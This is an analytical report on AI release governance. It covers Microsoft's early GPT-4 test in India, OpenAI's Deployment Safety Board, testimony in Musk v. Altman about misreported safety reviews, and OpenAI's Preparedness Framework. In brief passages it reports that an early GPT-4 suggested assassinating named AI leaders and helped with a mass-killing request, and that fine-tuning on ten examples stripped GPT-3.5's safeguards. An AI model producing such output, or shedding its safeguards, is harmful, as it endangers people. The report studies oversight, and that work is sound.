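Microsoft's best argument about timing is its spokesman's remark that a "predecessor" to the DSB approved the GPT-4 technology Microsoft released in early 2023. If the DSB was created later, Microsoft can't have broken the DSB's rule in 2022. Microsoft's 2023 paper is consistent with this, since it dates only the joint board's "processes" to 2021. The companies may not have agreed on capability thresholds until GPT-4 made them necessary.

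But a predecessor that reviewed and approved releases was doing the same job as the DSB. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw used the word "predecessor" only when denying the Indian test, not in the correction that Roose reports. If Microsoft believed that no board had authority over the tests, he had good reason to say so in that correction.

Altman also spoke of the joint board as if it were already operating. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, he told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later disputed the number. Still, his statement would have made little sense unless the directors expected changes to GPT-4 to go through such a committee. "Winter 2022" probably means the end of the year, because OpenAI only finished training the model in August. If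 so, the committee would have been operating within a few months of the test.

So some form of joint review almost certainly existed when Microsoft ran the test. Its exact terms are less certain, and the 2023 wording is the best available guide to them.

### Did an unfinished model qualify?

The DSB reviewed only models that reached a capability threshold, and Microsoft could argue that its version of GPT-4 had not reached one. Shaw called it "an early version", and Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's head of search, said that in November it was still not good enough. OpenAI may have handed it over before the main training run ended, so it may have been weaker than the GPT-4 that the public got in March. The board's review included finding out what a model could do, so perhaps nobody yet knew whether this one had reached the threshold.

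A language model gets most of its ability from the main training run. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 found that the next stage, which trains the model on human ratings of its responses, made little difference to its exam results. That stage mostly makes a model easier to control. An early version can therefore have nearly all of the final model's abilities but far fewer of its restraints.

Nathan Labenz, one of OpenAI's outside testers, recalls in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that OpenAI gave testers a "-safety" version of GPT-4 that it expected to refuse unsafe requests, but the model did not refuse when he asked how to kill as many people as possible. He told OpenAI that it did not have the model "anywhere close to under control". He still supported the launch of GPT-4 because he thought the good would dramatically outweigh the bad, but he warned that the next generation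 might be too dangerous to release.

In another of his tests, Labenz posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, and the early model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. He told Sherwood News that this version was like a car without seat belts, needlessly dangerous, "but we don't have them on the road". His reassurance depended on early versions staying with testers like him, but Microsoft had an early version in use in India. That version may not have been the one Labenz tested, and Bing may have added its own filters.

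Exempting unfinished models would have excused the versions with the fewest safeguards from review. The companies could tell without test results that this model might qualify for review, because OpenAI already knew how much computing power it had used, which was a common reason for a review.

### Was the flight a release or a stage of testing?

Software companies often test features on small groups of users without calling it a release. Microsoft seems to have thought about Bing Chat this way. In its 2023 paper, Microsoft described several rounds of red teaming "before our limited release preview" and then what its testers did "post release". By that usage, the release was the February 2023 preview, and everything earlier was development. In India, Microsoft had mixed some of a new model's answers into a chatbot that people there already used, without announcing a new product or opening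 a sign-up page.

Microsoft could also point out that OpenAI gave GPT-4 to dozens of outside red teamers before its release. No one has suggested that this counted as a release needing the DSB's approval.

The red teamers, however, had agreed to look for faults and knew what they were using. In its invitation, quoted by Sherwood News, OpenAI described a "private preview" and encouraged them to explore new uses. The Bing users were members of the public using a search engine. They had no special instructions and no contact at OpenAI, and to them a flight looked the same as a release.

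Microsoft's own wording also suggests that a release doesn't have to be large. It called the February preview a "limited release", and elsewhere in the paper it wrote of "release stages". If a preview for selected users is a release, the main difference between it and the flight is that the preview's users had asked to take part.

Microsoft would find it even harder to argue that the words "downstream deployment" don't cover the test. GPT-4 was OpenAI's model and Bing was Microsoft's product, so the test fits the phrase closely, and the published wording sets no minimum number of users. Microsoft would have to argue that "deployment" means a lasting launch and not a trial. That reading is possible, because OpenAI has used the word for the last stage of a model's life cycle. But the companies wanted a review "in advance of" deployment, which would have little point if either of them could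 try the model on the public first.

### Did the rule bind Microsoft?

Microsoft could also base a defence on its contract. No published term made its licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology conditional on the DSB's approval. A lawyer for Microsoft could argue that the board was a voluntary arrangement and so did not reduce rights the company had paid billions of dollars for.

This may be right as a matter of contract law, and it would help explain why there is no public record of OpenAI formally objecting to the test. But there is good evidence that Microsoft made a commitment, even if no court would enforce it. OpenAI told the British government that the board approved decisions "by either party", and Microsoft wrote that the two companies had defined the thresholds together.

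A rule for OpenAI alone would have made little sense, because Microsoft could adapt a model after receiving it and combine it with its own software. A board that reviewed only OpenAI's releases would have missed the version that Bing users used.

Microsoft most likely broke a commitment to its partner, but there is no public evidence that it broke the contract. Microsoft could reply that both companies wrote these descriptions in 2023, and that they may have extended the rule to Microsoft because of what happened in India. OpenAI did say that it had learned lessons from the GPT-4 review. But if the rule came after the test, it is odd that the board later approved a test that hadn't needed its approval.

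### Did later approval settle the matter?

Shaw said that the tests received approval afterwards, presumably meaning this to count in Microsoft's favour. Later approval does count in some settings. For example, a company's directors can often ratify a contract that an employee signed without authority, and the law then treats the contract as valid from the start. If the DSB reviewed the tests and found the risk acceptable, one could say that Microsoft had made a paperwork mistake, which the board then corrected.

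Approving a contract after the fact works because the parties can still undo the deal if the directors refuse. But the safety board was supposed to decide whether people should be exposed to a model, and it gave its approval after they already had been. A refusal could have ended the test, if it was still running, but could not have taken back the answers people had already received.

When the board later reviewed the test, its members knew that it had not caused a disaster, which the people who started it could not have known. They may also have been under more pressure to agree than they would have been beforehand, because refusing would have meant telling Microsoft that it had already done something wrong while it was preparing a major launch. Their approval in those conditions is weak evidence that they would have approved the test in advance.

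In Musk v. Altman, Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, the governance expert, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Schizer said that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe, according to Piedmont Exedra. The same reasoning applies to Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India. The lawyer also asked him about that test, according to SarkariForms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a repost of a Business Insider article. Schizer answered, "If the CEO is withholding that information, it's a big problem." He was referring to Altman's duty to keep OpenAI's directors informed, which approval from the DSB would not have fulfilled.

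Shaw's statement about later approval, together with the wording on downstream deployment, makes it more likely than not that the rule covered the flight. He did not say that the approval was unnecessary, and most people who hear that a test "received later approval" will assume that it should have had approval earlier. His statement is not strictly an admission that Microsoft needed approval, because companies sometimes seek approval out of caution and he may have been referring to the approval of the February launch.

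### Should a board review pilots at all?

Even if Microsoft broke the rule, the rule may have been a bad one. People who favour live testing, as Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi did, believe that a laboratory cannot reproduce what the public will do with a chatbot. They consider a small live test cautious because it exposes few people, engineers can switch it off within minutes, and what they learn protects the many more people who will use the finished product. A review board that requires evidence before allowing such a test may be asking for something only the test can provide.

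Bing Chat is some evidence for this. It went through rounds of red teaming before the preview, but Microsoft saw the need to cap the length of conversations only after the public had tried it.

The Indian test makes a much weaker case for live testing. Windows Central argued that the hostile replies there called into question the ethics of releasing Bing Chat so early. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* went further and concluded that Microsoft knew about the flaws and launched anyway. Mikhail Parakhin's account suggests instead that the complaints never reached his team. Either way, the test did not do what defenders of live tests expect, which requires someone to read the complaints and have the authority to act on them.

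The first argument for prior review is that the users in India had not agreed to try an unreleased model. Microsoft also did not tell the public about the test until later. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney* described such disclosure as the bare minimum under Microsoft's own principle of transparency. A person who accepts a chatbot that an old notice called experimental has not agreed to every model the company later puts in it.

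In a live test, any harm also happens before the results are in. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, told Roose that he had not signed up for an attitude of "Let's put things out into the world and see what happens". The harm from that attitude is modest for a search engine that insults people. It would be much greater for a model that could help someone build a weapon, since a single user might be enough to cause it and keeping the test small would offer little protection.

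An exception for small tests would also be hard to limit. One per cent of a service with 100 million users is a million people. A team could run a test on one per cent of users, then five, then twenty, and describe each increase as a modest extension of the last. The worry about precedent that Rosie Campbell raised in her testimony applies most strongly here, because the team that wants to launch would also decide what counts as small.

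Some critics ask for more testing than any company can do. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wrote that in an ideal world new products would stay in the lab until companies had "fully tested" them and made them safe. No company can fully test a chatbot that accepts any question in any language, so under this standard none could release one.

A board can approve a pilot without demanding proof that the product is finished, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The board could limit the number of users, require a notice, name someone to read complaints and decide in advance what would end the test. Such a review might take only days. It would have addressed the main failures in India, and Microsoft would still have learned what it hoped to learn from the test.

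### Ethics boards and company experiments

Universities have dealt with a similar problem for decades. In the United States, federal rules require an institutional review board, a committee with at least one member from outside the institution, to approve most government-funded research on people before it starts. Some low-risk studies are exempt, but researchers are normally expected to have someone else confirm the exemption. Ethics boards also generally refuse to approve studies retroactively, for much the same reasons that the DSB's later approval is unconvincing.

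Federal research rules usually don't cover A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. The rules define research as work designed to produce generalisable knowledge, whereas a company running an A/B test mostly wants to know which version of its own product works better. Work paid for with private money is also usually outside the rules.

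In 2014, Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, reported an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of the positive or negative posts in their news feeds. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. The effects were tiny, but many readers were angry that Facebook had tried to alter people's moods without asking them.

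The paper argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy. Cornell University's review board had decided that the project did not need its review, because Facebook had run the experiment itself and Cornell's researchers had worked only with the results. The journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, then published an expression of concern that the study may not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out, though it acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules. Later that year Facebook announced an internal panel to review sensitive research.

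Under these rules as written, Microsoft's flight was an ordinary product test, and no ethics board had to review it. Whether it deserved the exemption is a separate question. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer has defended many company experiments on the ground that people object to comparing two versions even when they would accept either one if the company imposed it on everyone. If both versions are acceptable, she argues, it is hard to see what is wrong with finding out which is better.

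That argument works well for two layouts of a search page, and arguably for Facebook's news feed, which already selected posts by formula. It does not work for early GPT-4, because Microsoft needed the DSB's approval to give that model to everyone, and that approval would have made the model an acceptable option. The possible harms were also harder to predict, since nobody at Microsoft could list in advance what the new model would write, whereas Facebook's researchers chose among posts that users' friends had already written.

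### How three laws would classify the flight

None of the main AI laws existed in 2022, but legislators have since had to decide when a test becomes a deployment. California's SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination ...", unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The definition matters because the law focuses on duties at the deployment stage, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

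New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. "Operating" could include a flight that a company refused to call a deployment. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the legislature also declared that developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". Microsoft could cite this declaration to argue that a small test needs only a little care, but the declaration is a statement of purpose and creates no exemption.

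The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to the Indian case because it has a separate category for testing in real-world conditions. Such a test counts as placing a system on the market unless the company meets a list of conditions, which normally include the informed consent of the people involved. The Act's exemption for research and testing before a product reaches the market expressly excludes real-world testing.

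The Indian test had two steps that these laws could treat differently. OpenAI gave the model to Microsoft, and Microsoft then showed the model's answers to Bing users. The table assumes that both steps happened today, within each law's territory, with a model large enough for the law to cover.

| Law | OpenAI gives Microsoft the model | Microsoft shows its answers to users |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Deployment, unless the main purpose was to develop or evaluate the model | Users are third parties, but Microsoft did not train the model and owes no report |
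| New York, RAISE Act | Probably the same as in California, whose law New York followed closely | The model is operating, but Microsoft is not its "frontier developer" |
| EU AI Act | Probably placing the model on the market, since OpenAI supplied it commercially | No exemption as a real-world test without users' consent |

The California exception would cause the most argument. OpenAI could say that Microsoft was still evaluating GPT-4. But Microsoft's engineers had connected the model to Bing's search index and were building a product, so they were evaluating Bing at least as much as the model. If a court rejected OpenAI's argument, the duty would fall on OpenAI. Clearwater, in *Unlocking AI Transparency*, stresses that California's obligations apply to very large developers and not to the companies that deploy their models. New York draws the same line. A company that only hosts or builds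 on other developers' models is not a frontier developer there, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The joint DSB rule was stricter in this respect because it also covered the partner.

It was also stricter about approval. A large developer in California must publish summaries of its risk assessments "before, or concurrently with" deployment, according to Counsel Stack's text of the statute, but it does not need anyone's approval to go ahead. In the EU, a company that wants to test a high-risk system on the public, such as software that screens job applicants, must first send its plan to a national authority and get approval, although 30 days of silence usually counts as approval. A search chatbot is not normally high-risk, so this procedure would not have applied to Bing.

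Neither state law would have covered GPT-4 itself, because both start at 10^26 computing operations. According to Davis Polk, that total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, but the research group Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and GPT-4 probably exceeded that level, but a test confined to users in India would have been outside the EU market.

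## Sworn testimony and reporting on other disputed approvals

There were two more disputes about safety approvals inside OpenAI, one over extra features for GPT-4 and the other over a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. In both, former colleagues say Altman gave them wrong information about what the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had approved or needed to see. The evidence on GPT-4 Turbo is stronger because the executive who dealt with it testified under oath in Musk v. Altman. She said the model did go through the board. Several retellings leave this out or contradict it.

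### The GPT-4 features

Keach Hagey and The New Yorker both report that Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that GPT-4 enhancements had been approved, and that Helen Toner found this was partly untrue. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises Hagey's account, in which only one of the three enhancements had approval. The New Yorker's article on Altman, which its two reporters discussed on a Lawfare podcast (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), refers to several features without giving a total. In its account, Toner asked for the paperwork and found that some of the features, including fine-tuning and a personal assistant, lacked approval.

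Both were reasonable things for a safety board to examine. Fine-tuning lets customers train a model further on their own examples, which can undo the developer's safety training. In October 2023, academic researchers removed many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. A personal assistant may act for its user, for instance by sending messages, so its mistakes can have consequences beyond a bad answer.

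The two counts may well agree. If fine-tuning and the assistant were the only features without approval, then one of Hagey's three was approved, which matches the number Toner is said to have found. But both accounts could come from Toner or people she told, so the match is not independent confirmation. thezvi repeats Hagey's numbers without adding evidence.

Toner had made a more general complaint in a May 2024 podcast, before either account appeared. She said that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, and that he always had a harmless-sounding explanation when they raised a concern (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

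The committee could have refused the two features, still been considering them, or never received them, and neither count shows which. If it was about to approve them, Altman may have spoken too soon, which would again be a harmless explanation. If it had refused them, his statement would be much harder to excuse, and the refusal would be a rare example of the joint board turning something down.

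The misstatement probably did not immediately lead OpenAI to release an unreviewed fine-tuning service to the public. OpenAI announced limited access to GPT-4 fine-tuning in November 2023, almost a year after Altman spoke to the directors, so the DSB had time to approve it before then.

The dispute also fits OpenAI's description of the DSB, as approving decisions, better than Microsoft's, as reviewing models. If the committee could approve one GPT-4 feature and not another, a single review of the model did not cover everything either company might do with it.

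Approvals also appear to have left written records that a director could get by asking, but directors had to know what to ask for. Toner testified that directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said. She could check the GPT-4 features because Altman had mentioned them, but he had not mentioned the test in India.

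Even a genuine approval was only as reliable as the tests behind it. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to The Verge's live coverage, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Her testimony suggests that the process improved somewhat while she was a director.

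### What Altman told Murati about the lawyers

Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024 and now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab. On 6 May 2026 the court played a video of her sworn pretrial deposition. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No."

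Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021 and later became chief strategy officer. She testified that Kwon's version and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she then made sure the board reviewed the model.

Peters does not name the model, but an earlier deposition shows that it was GPT-4 Turbo. In October 2025 Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, questioned the company's co-founder Ilya Sutskever about a memo he had written for the directors before they dismissed Altman. One section was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Eddy called the subject of that section "the Turbo matter" and asked about GPT-4 Turbo by name, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

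OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the directors dismissed Altman. It was cheaper to run than GPT-4 and could take in far longer documents. Whether it needed the DSB's approval is debatable. Altman had told senators that June that models technically similar to those already in use did not go to the safety board, and a cheaper GPT-4 might fit that description. thezvi, who thinks Altman deserved to lose his job, calls the idea of skipping the board "not crazy" and objects only to what Altman said about the lawyers. Murati may also have been unsure, since someone who sends a model for review "to be safe" does not necessarily believe the rule requires it.

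It would help to know exactly what Kwon said. No law required a DSB review in 2023, so he could truthfully have said that there was no legal obligation, and Altman might have carelessly passed this on as a decision that the company's own rule did not apply. Murati's quoted words are consistent with that, because she said only that the two men's versions differed. Hagey's account is harder to reconcile with it, because in thezvi's summary the head lawyer denied having said what Altman attributed to him.

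In the exchange that Peters quotes, Murati testified that Altman's statement was untrue. Many headlines turned this into an accusation of lying, but Altman could have believed the statement. Her other answers make an honest mistake seem less likely, though they do not rule it out. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when asked whether by autumn 2023 she saw Altman as candid with her, she paused for a long time and said "not always".

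The chief executive, Sam Altman, the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and a lawyer gave different answers on whether the DSB needed to review the model. Murati settled it by sending the model to the board. There is no sign that the DSB asked for the model itself or had to agree before anyone could declare it exempt. The safeguard worked because Murati did not take Altman's word for it, and a busier or more trusting executive might have done so.

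### Did OpenAI release GPT-4 Turbo without a review?

The day after the court played Murati's video, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo presented governance expert David Schizer with the premise that the model was released without a review and that Altman falsely told others it did not need one. Murati's testimony supports the claim about the false statement but contradicts the claim about the release.

Schizer was not vouching for either. As an expert witness, he gave opinions on facts that the lawyers hoped to prove, and Piedmont Exedra notes that his answers depended on Molo proving them. If the DSB did review GPT-4 Turbo, his opinion that directors cannot accept an unreviewed release does not apply in this case. His view that a chief executive must give directors complete and reliable information does not depend on whether that review took place.

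Murati's account, as Peters reports it, includes neither a date nor a result for the DSB's review of GPT-4 Turbo. The natural reading is that the review came before the release, since it would be odd to say that she "made sure" of a review that came too late to matter. If the DSB reviewed the model only after its release, Molo's version and Murati's could both be true. The DSB's own file on the model would settle when the review took place.

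According to SarkariForms, Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that Altman had wrongly cited the legal department when he said GPT-4 Turbo needed no review "before its launch in India". This account combines two separate events, because Microsoft's test in India took place about a year before GPT-4 Turbo came out. Either McCauley or the reporter may have made the mistake. The account is poor evidence for a third incident, and nobody else has described one.

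| Account | Did GPT-4 Turbo go through the DSB? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Murati's testimony | Yes, she made sure of it | Sworn and first-hand |
| Sutskever's testimony | He does not know | Sworn, but he relied on Murati |
| Molo's question to Schizer | No | A lawyer's assumption |
| thezvi | Implies that it did not | Commentary on Hagey's account |

Murati's account is by far the best of these. She was there, and it was not in her interest to invent the review, because saying that Altman had misled her and the model had been released unchecked would have done more damage to a competitor. Most likely, Altman gave her wrong information about the lawyers' view and OpenAI had the model reviewed anyway.

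### The replies from OpenAI and Altman

OpenAI responded most directly through Eddy's questions to Sutskever. Sutskever's memo ran to 52 pages and began with the charge that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying". Eddy's questions about its DSB section established that all the screenshots there came from Murati and that Sutskever had never spoken to Kwon about the matter. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. He also did not know whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. "But back then, I thought I knew it."

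Sutskever's memo also included an allegation about why Altman left Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran, and another about Greg Brockman's departure from the payments company Stripe. Both came from Murati, and again Sutskever had not checked them with the people concerned. He told Eddy that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but also said that no new facts had changed his view.

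This questioning was effective, but it weakened the memo more than the allegation. Sutskever and Murati should be counted as one witness on GPT-4 Turbo, though the questioning gives no reason to doubt what Murati herself heard from Altman and Kwon.

Altman did not know about the claim concerning the lawyers, so he could not answer it before his dismissal. Apparently nobody put it to Kwon either while the directors were deciding what to do. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, using a form of disappearing email. He testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

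On 12 May 2026, Musk's lawyers confronted Altman with the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner, and he replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. His reply answers a general attack on his character but does not explain what Kwon told him about GPT-4 Turbo, or why he thought the GPT-4 features had approval. When The Verge asked him why the directors had lost trust in him, he said that would be "a better question for them".

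Murati's testimony gives OpenAI a better defence. She said that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related", and that she had wanted him to lead with clarity and not undermine her. She was complaining that he had made her job harder, with the conflicting accounts of the lawyers' advice as one example. She was not claiming that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous or that OpenAI had hidden a hazard from the public. That makes the dispute less alarming than some of the coverage suggested, but she did not take back any of the facts.

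Microsoft's lawyers said less about reviews. One of them, Randall Jackson, cross-examined Schizer and argued that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he did not need to understand AI to know what a nonprofit's directors must do. According to Piedmont Exedra, Jackson's main point was that the nonprofit's stake in OpenAI's business was worth an estimated $200 billion.

### The WilmerHale review

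After Altman's return, OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors who dismissed him, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It found that those directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" and that they had moved quickly, without conducting a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond.

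WilmerHale's published summary explains why the directors acted. It makes no finding on whether the statements about the GPT-4 features or GPT-4 Turbo were true, so it does not clear Altman of wrongdoing over safety reviews. Directors who catch a chief executive misreporting safety approvals can lose trust in him without thinking that any product is unsafe, and the summary would describe that as a breakdown of trust.

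Toner's explanation largely matches WilmerHale's on this point. Hetzner reports that she denied a technical breakthrough had frightened the directors and blamed a long pattern of dishonesty. She and the new directors differed mainly over how serious the pattern was. She thought it made the directors' position unworkable, but the new directors kept Altman on. OpenAI did not publish WilmerHale's full findings, so outsiders cannot tell how closely, if at all, the firm looked at the DSB's records.

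### How reliable the witnesses are

One clear advantage of the court testimony over the journalism is that Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley all spoke under oath and risked prosecution if they lied. But the jury heard about GPT-4 Turbo two and a half years after the events. Musk's lawyers also called the witnesses and chose much of what the jury saw of the recorded depositions. They wanted to prove that Altman was dishonest, so they had little reason to dwell on any review that did take place.

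Sutskever's memo makes up for some of this. It is secondhand, but he wrote it before the dismissal and before Musk sued in 2024. The story about Altman, Kwon and the DSB already existed in 2023, with screenshots, so Murati cannot have made it up for the trial or to help a company she had not yet founded.

Murati's conduct at the time is harder to interpret. Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that she supplied much of the material against Altman, then was the first to sign the employees' letter demanding that the directors resign. While the outcome was in doubt, she texted Altman that she hoped Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could "help undo this". Toner testified that Murati had held back to see "which way the wind would blow", without understanding that "she was the wind".

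Murati probably fought to bring Altman back because she feared that the company would collapse, and she could have done so while believing that he had misled her about a safety review. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She had been complaining about Altman since at least 30 September 2022, when she wrote a list of criticisms about constant panic, changing priorities and decisions that bypassed her, which she apparently shared with him directly. Her description of the GPT-4 Turbo dispute as a management problem is consistent with that list.

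Toner believed that Altman had lied to other directors to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with its rival Anthropic. This quarrel gives her a motive, but the paper appeared in October 2023, well after Altman's claim about the GPT-4 features. If she asked for the paperwork soon after that claim, the quarrel cannot explain why she asked.

The accusers also disagreed with one another. Sutskever testified that he thought publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that he had at one point supported removing Toner. Toner criticised Murati in sworn testimony, and Murati criticised the directors' decision. Given these disagreements, they probably did not coordinate a story. But they did share information, and nearly all of it on GPT-4 Turbo came from Murati.

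Schizer witnessed none of these events, so his testimony can help establish what directors should do when a chief executive misreports a review, but not whether Altman did so. He had never been an expert witness before. He charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 from the case. High fees are common for such work and do not make his opinion wrong.

### What the verdict settled

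On 18 May 2026 the jury unanimously rejected Musk's claims after less than two hours of deliberation, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*. The jurors found that he had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it as the court's own and dismissed the claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reports. Musk called the decision a "technicality" and said he would appeal.

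The jurors found that Musk had missed the deadline to sue, so they did not need to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Altman had misled Murati or Toner. Their quick verdict doesn't show what they thought of the witnesses, because they could have believed all of Murati's testimony and still found that Musk waited too long. The verdict therefore neither clears Altman over safety reviews nor proves the testimony against him.

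A win for Musk might not have settled these disputes either, because jurors could have decided for him without agreeing on what happened to GPT-4 Turbo. He wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of OpenAI's restructuring, and the removal of Altman and Brockman from their posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The DSB came up as evidence about Altman's honesty and OpenAI's priorities, and Musk was not suing over a missed review.

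An appeal would probably begin with the question of timing. A jury would have reason to weigh Murati's account again only if Musk won on that question and a court then held a new trial. In that case, OpenAI or Microsoft might have to produce the DSB's records.

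## Who decides on a release today

At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision to release a model. Executives also decide at Microsoft. The biggest change since the Indian test is that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, can halt a release. OpenAI confirmed this power in a signed agreement with California's attorney general. Neither company mentions the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) in its current rules on who decides.

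### From test results to a decision at OpenAI

OpenAI follows its *Preparedness Framework*, which it last revised in April 2025. The framework tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability would significantly increase an existing danger, while one with Critical capability could create a new kind of danger.

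Staff first work out whether the framework applies. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and any major change in how people can use an older model, such as allowing fine-tuning. Fine-tuning, one of the GPT-4 features that Helen Toner found lacked approval, could therefore require a new review. The framework also covers a minor update that proves unexpectedly capable. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides unclear cases. Nobody is known to have had a comparable role in the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo.

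Automated tests come next, and the SAG receives the results in a Capabilities Report. Staff are supposed to test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, because a determined attacker might get around the refusals. The SAG can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold. It can also ask for further research, such as laboratory studies by outside experts.

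If a model reaches High capability, staff write a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works and the risk that remains. The SAG then recommends release, asks for more tests, or proposes stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

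Leaders do not have to follow the SAG's advice. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. Leaders can also decide without the SAG, since OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". They appoint its members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. In 2025 the chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, according to the newsletter Obsolete. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter that rotation balances continuity with fresh perspectives. One-year terms also mean that members who often object to launches soon need the leaders they frustrate to reappoint them.

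OpenAI can lower its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to conclude that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, though no outsider has to agree. It would also have to announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, thought OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework was more sensibly structured than the old one. But he wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards set no required level of assurance. OpenAI does tell staff to set a target for how well each safeguard should work, but staff choose the target themselves, so the criticism is largely fair.

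The framework is also out of date. In it, OpenAI said it expected to update the text before any model reached Critical capability. The 2025 text was still in force when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported that a new version was under way, but OpenAI does not appear to have published it yet. Not For Private Gain complains that the company improvised Astra's safeguards when it should have had a standard ready.

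Some of OpenAI's safeguards apply long before a release. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitoring of the company's most capable models when they use tools during certain kinds of training and testing. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are otherwise expected to pause the activity. These teams can therefore stop a dangerous experiment, but only leaders can approve a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, also treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own safeguards.

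It is less clear who prepares the evidence for the SAG. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but that OpenAI says the team still exists. The SAG may notice little difference if the specialists still do the same work on other teams, but if fewer people now do it, the SAG could be approving models on less evidence even if its written powers are unchanged.

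### The Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release

Under the Preparedness Framework, the SSC can demand reports and review decisions, and the full board can reverse those decisions. Under the framework alone, OpenAI could release a model before any independent director had looked at it. The SSC's stronger powers appear in the agreements that allowed OpenAI to restructure its business in October 2025.

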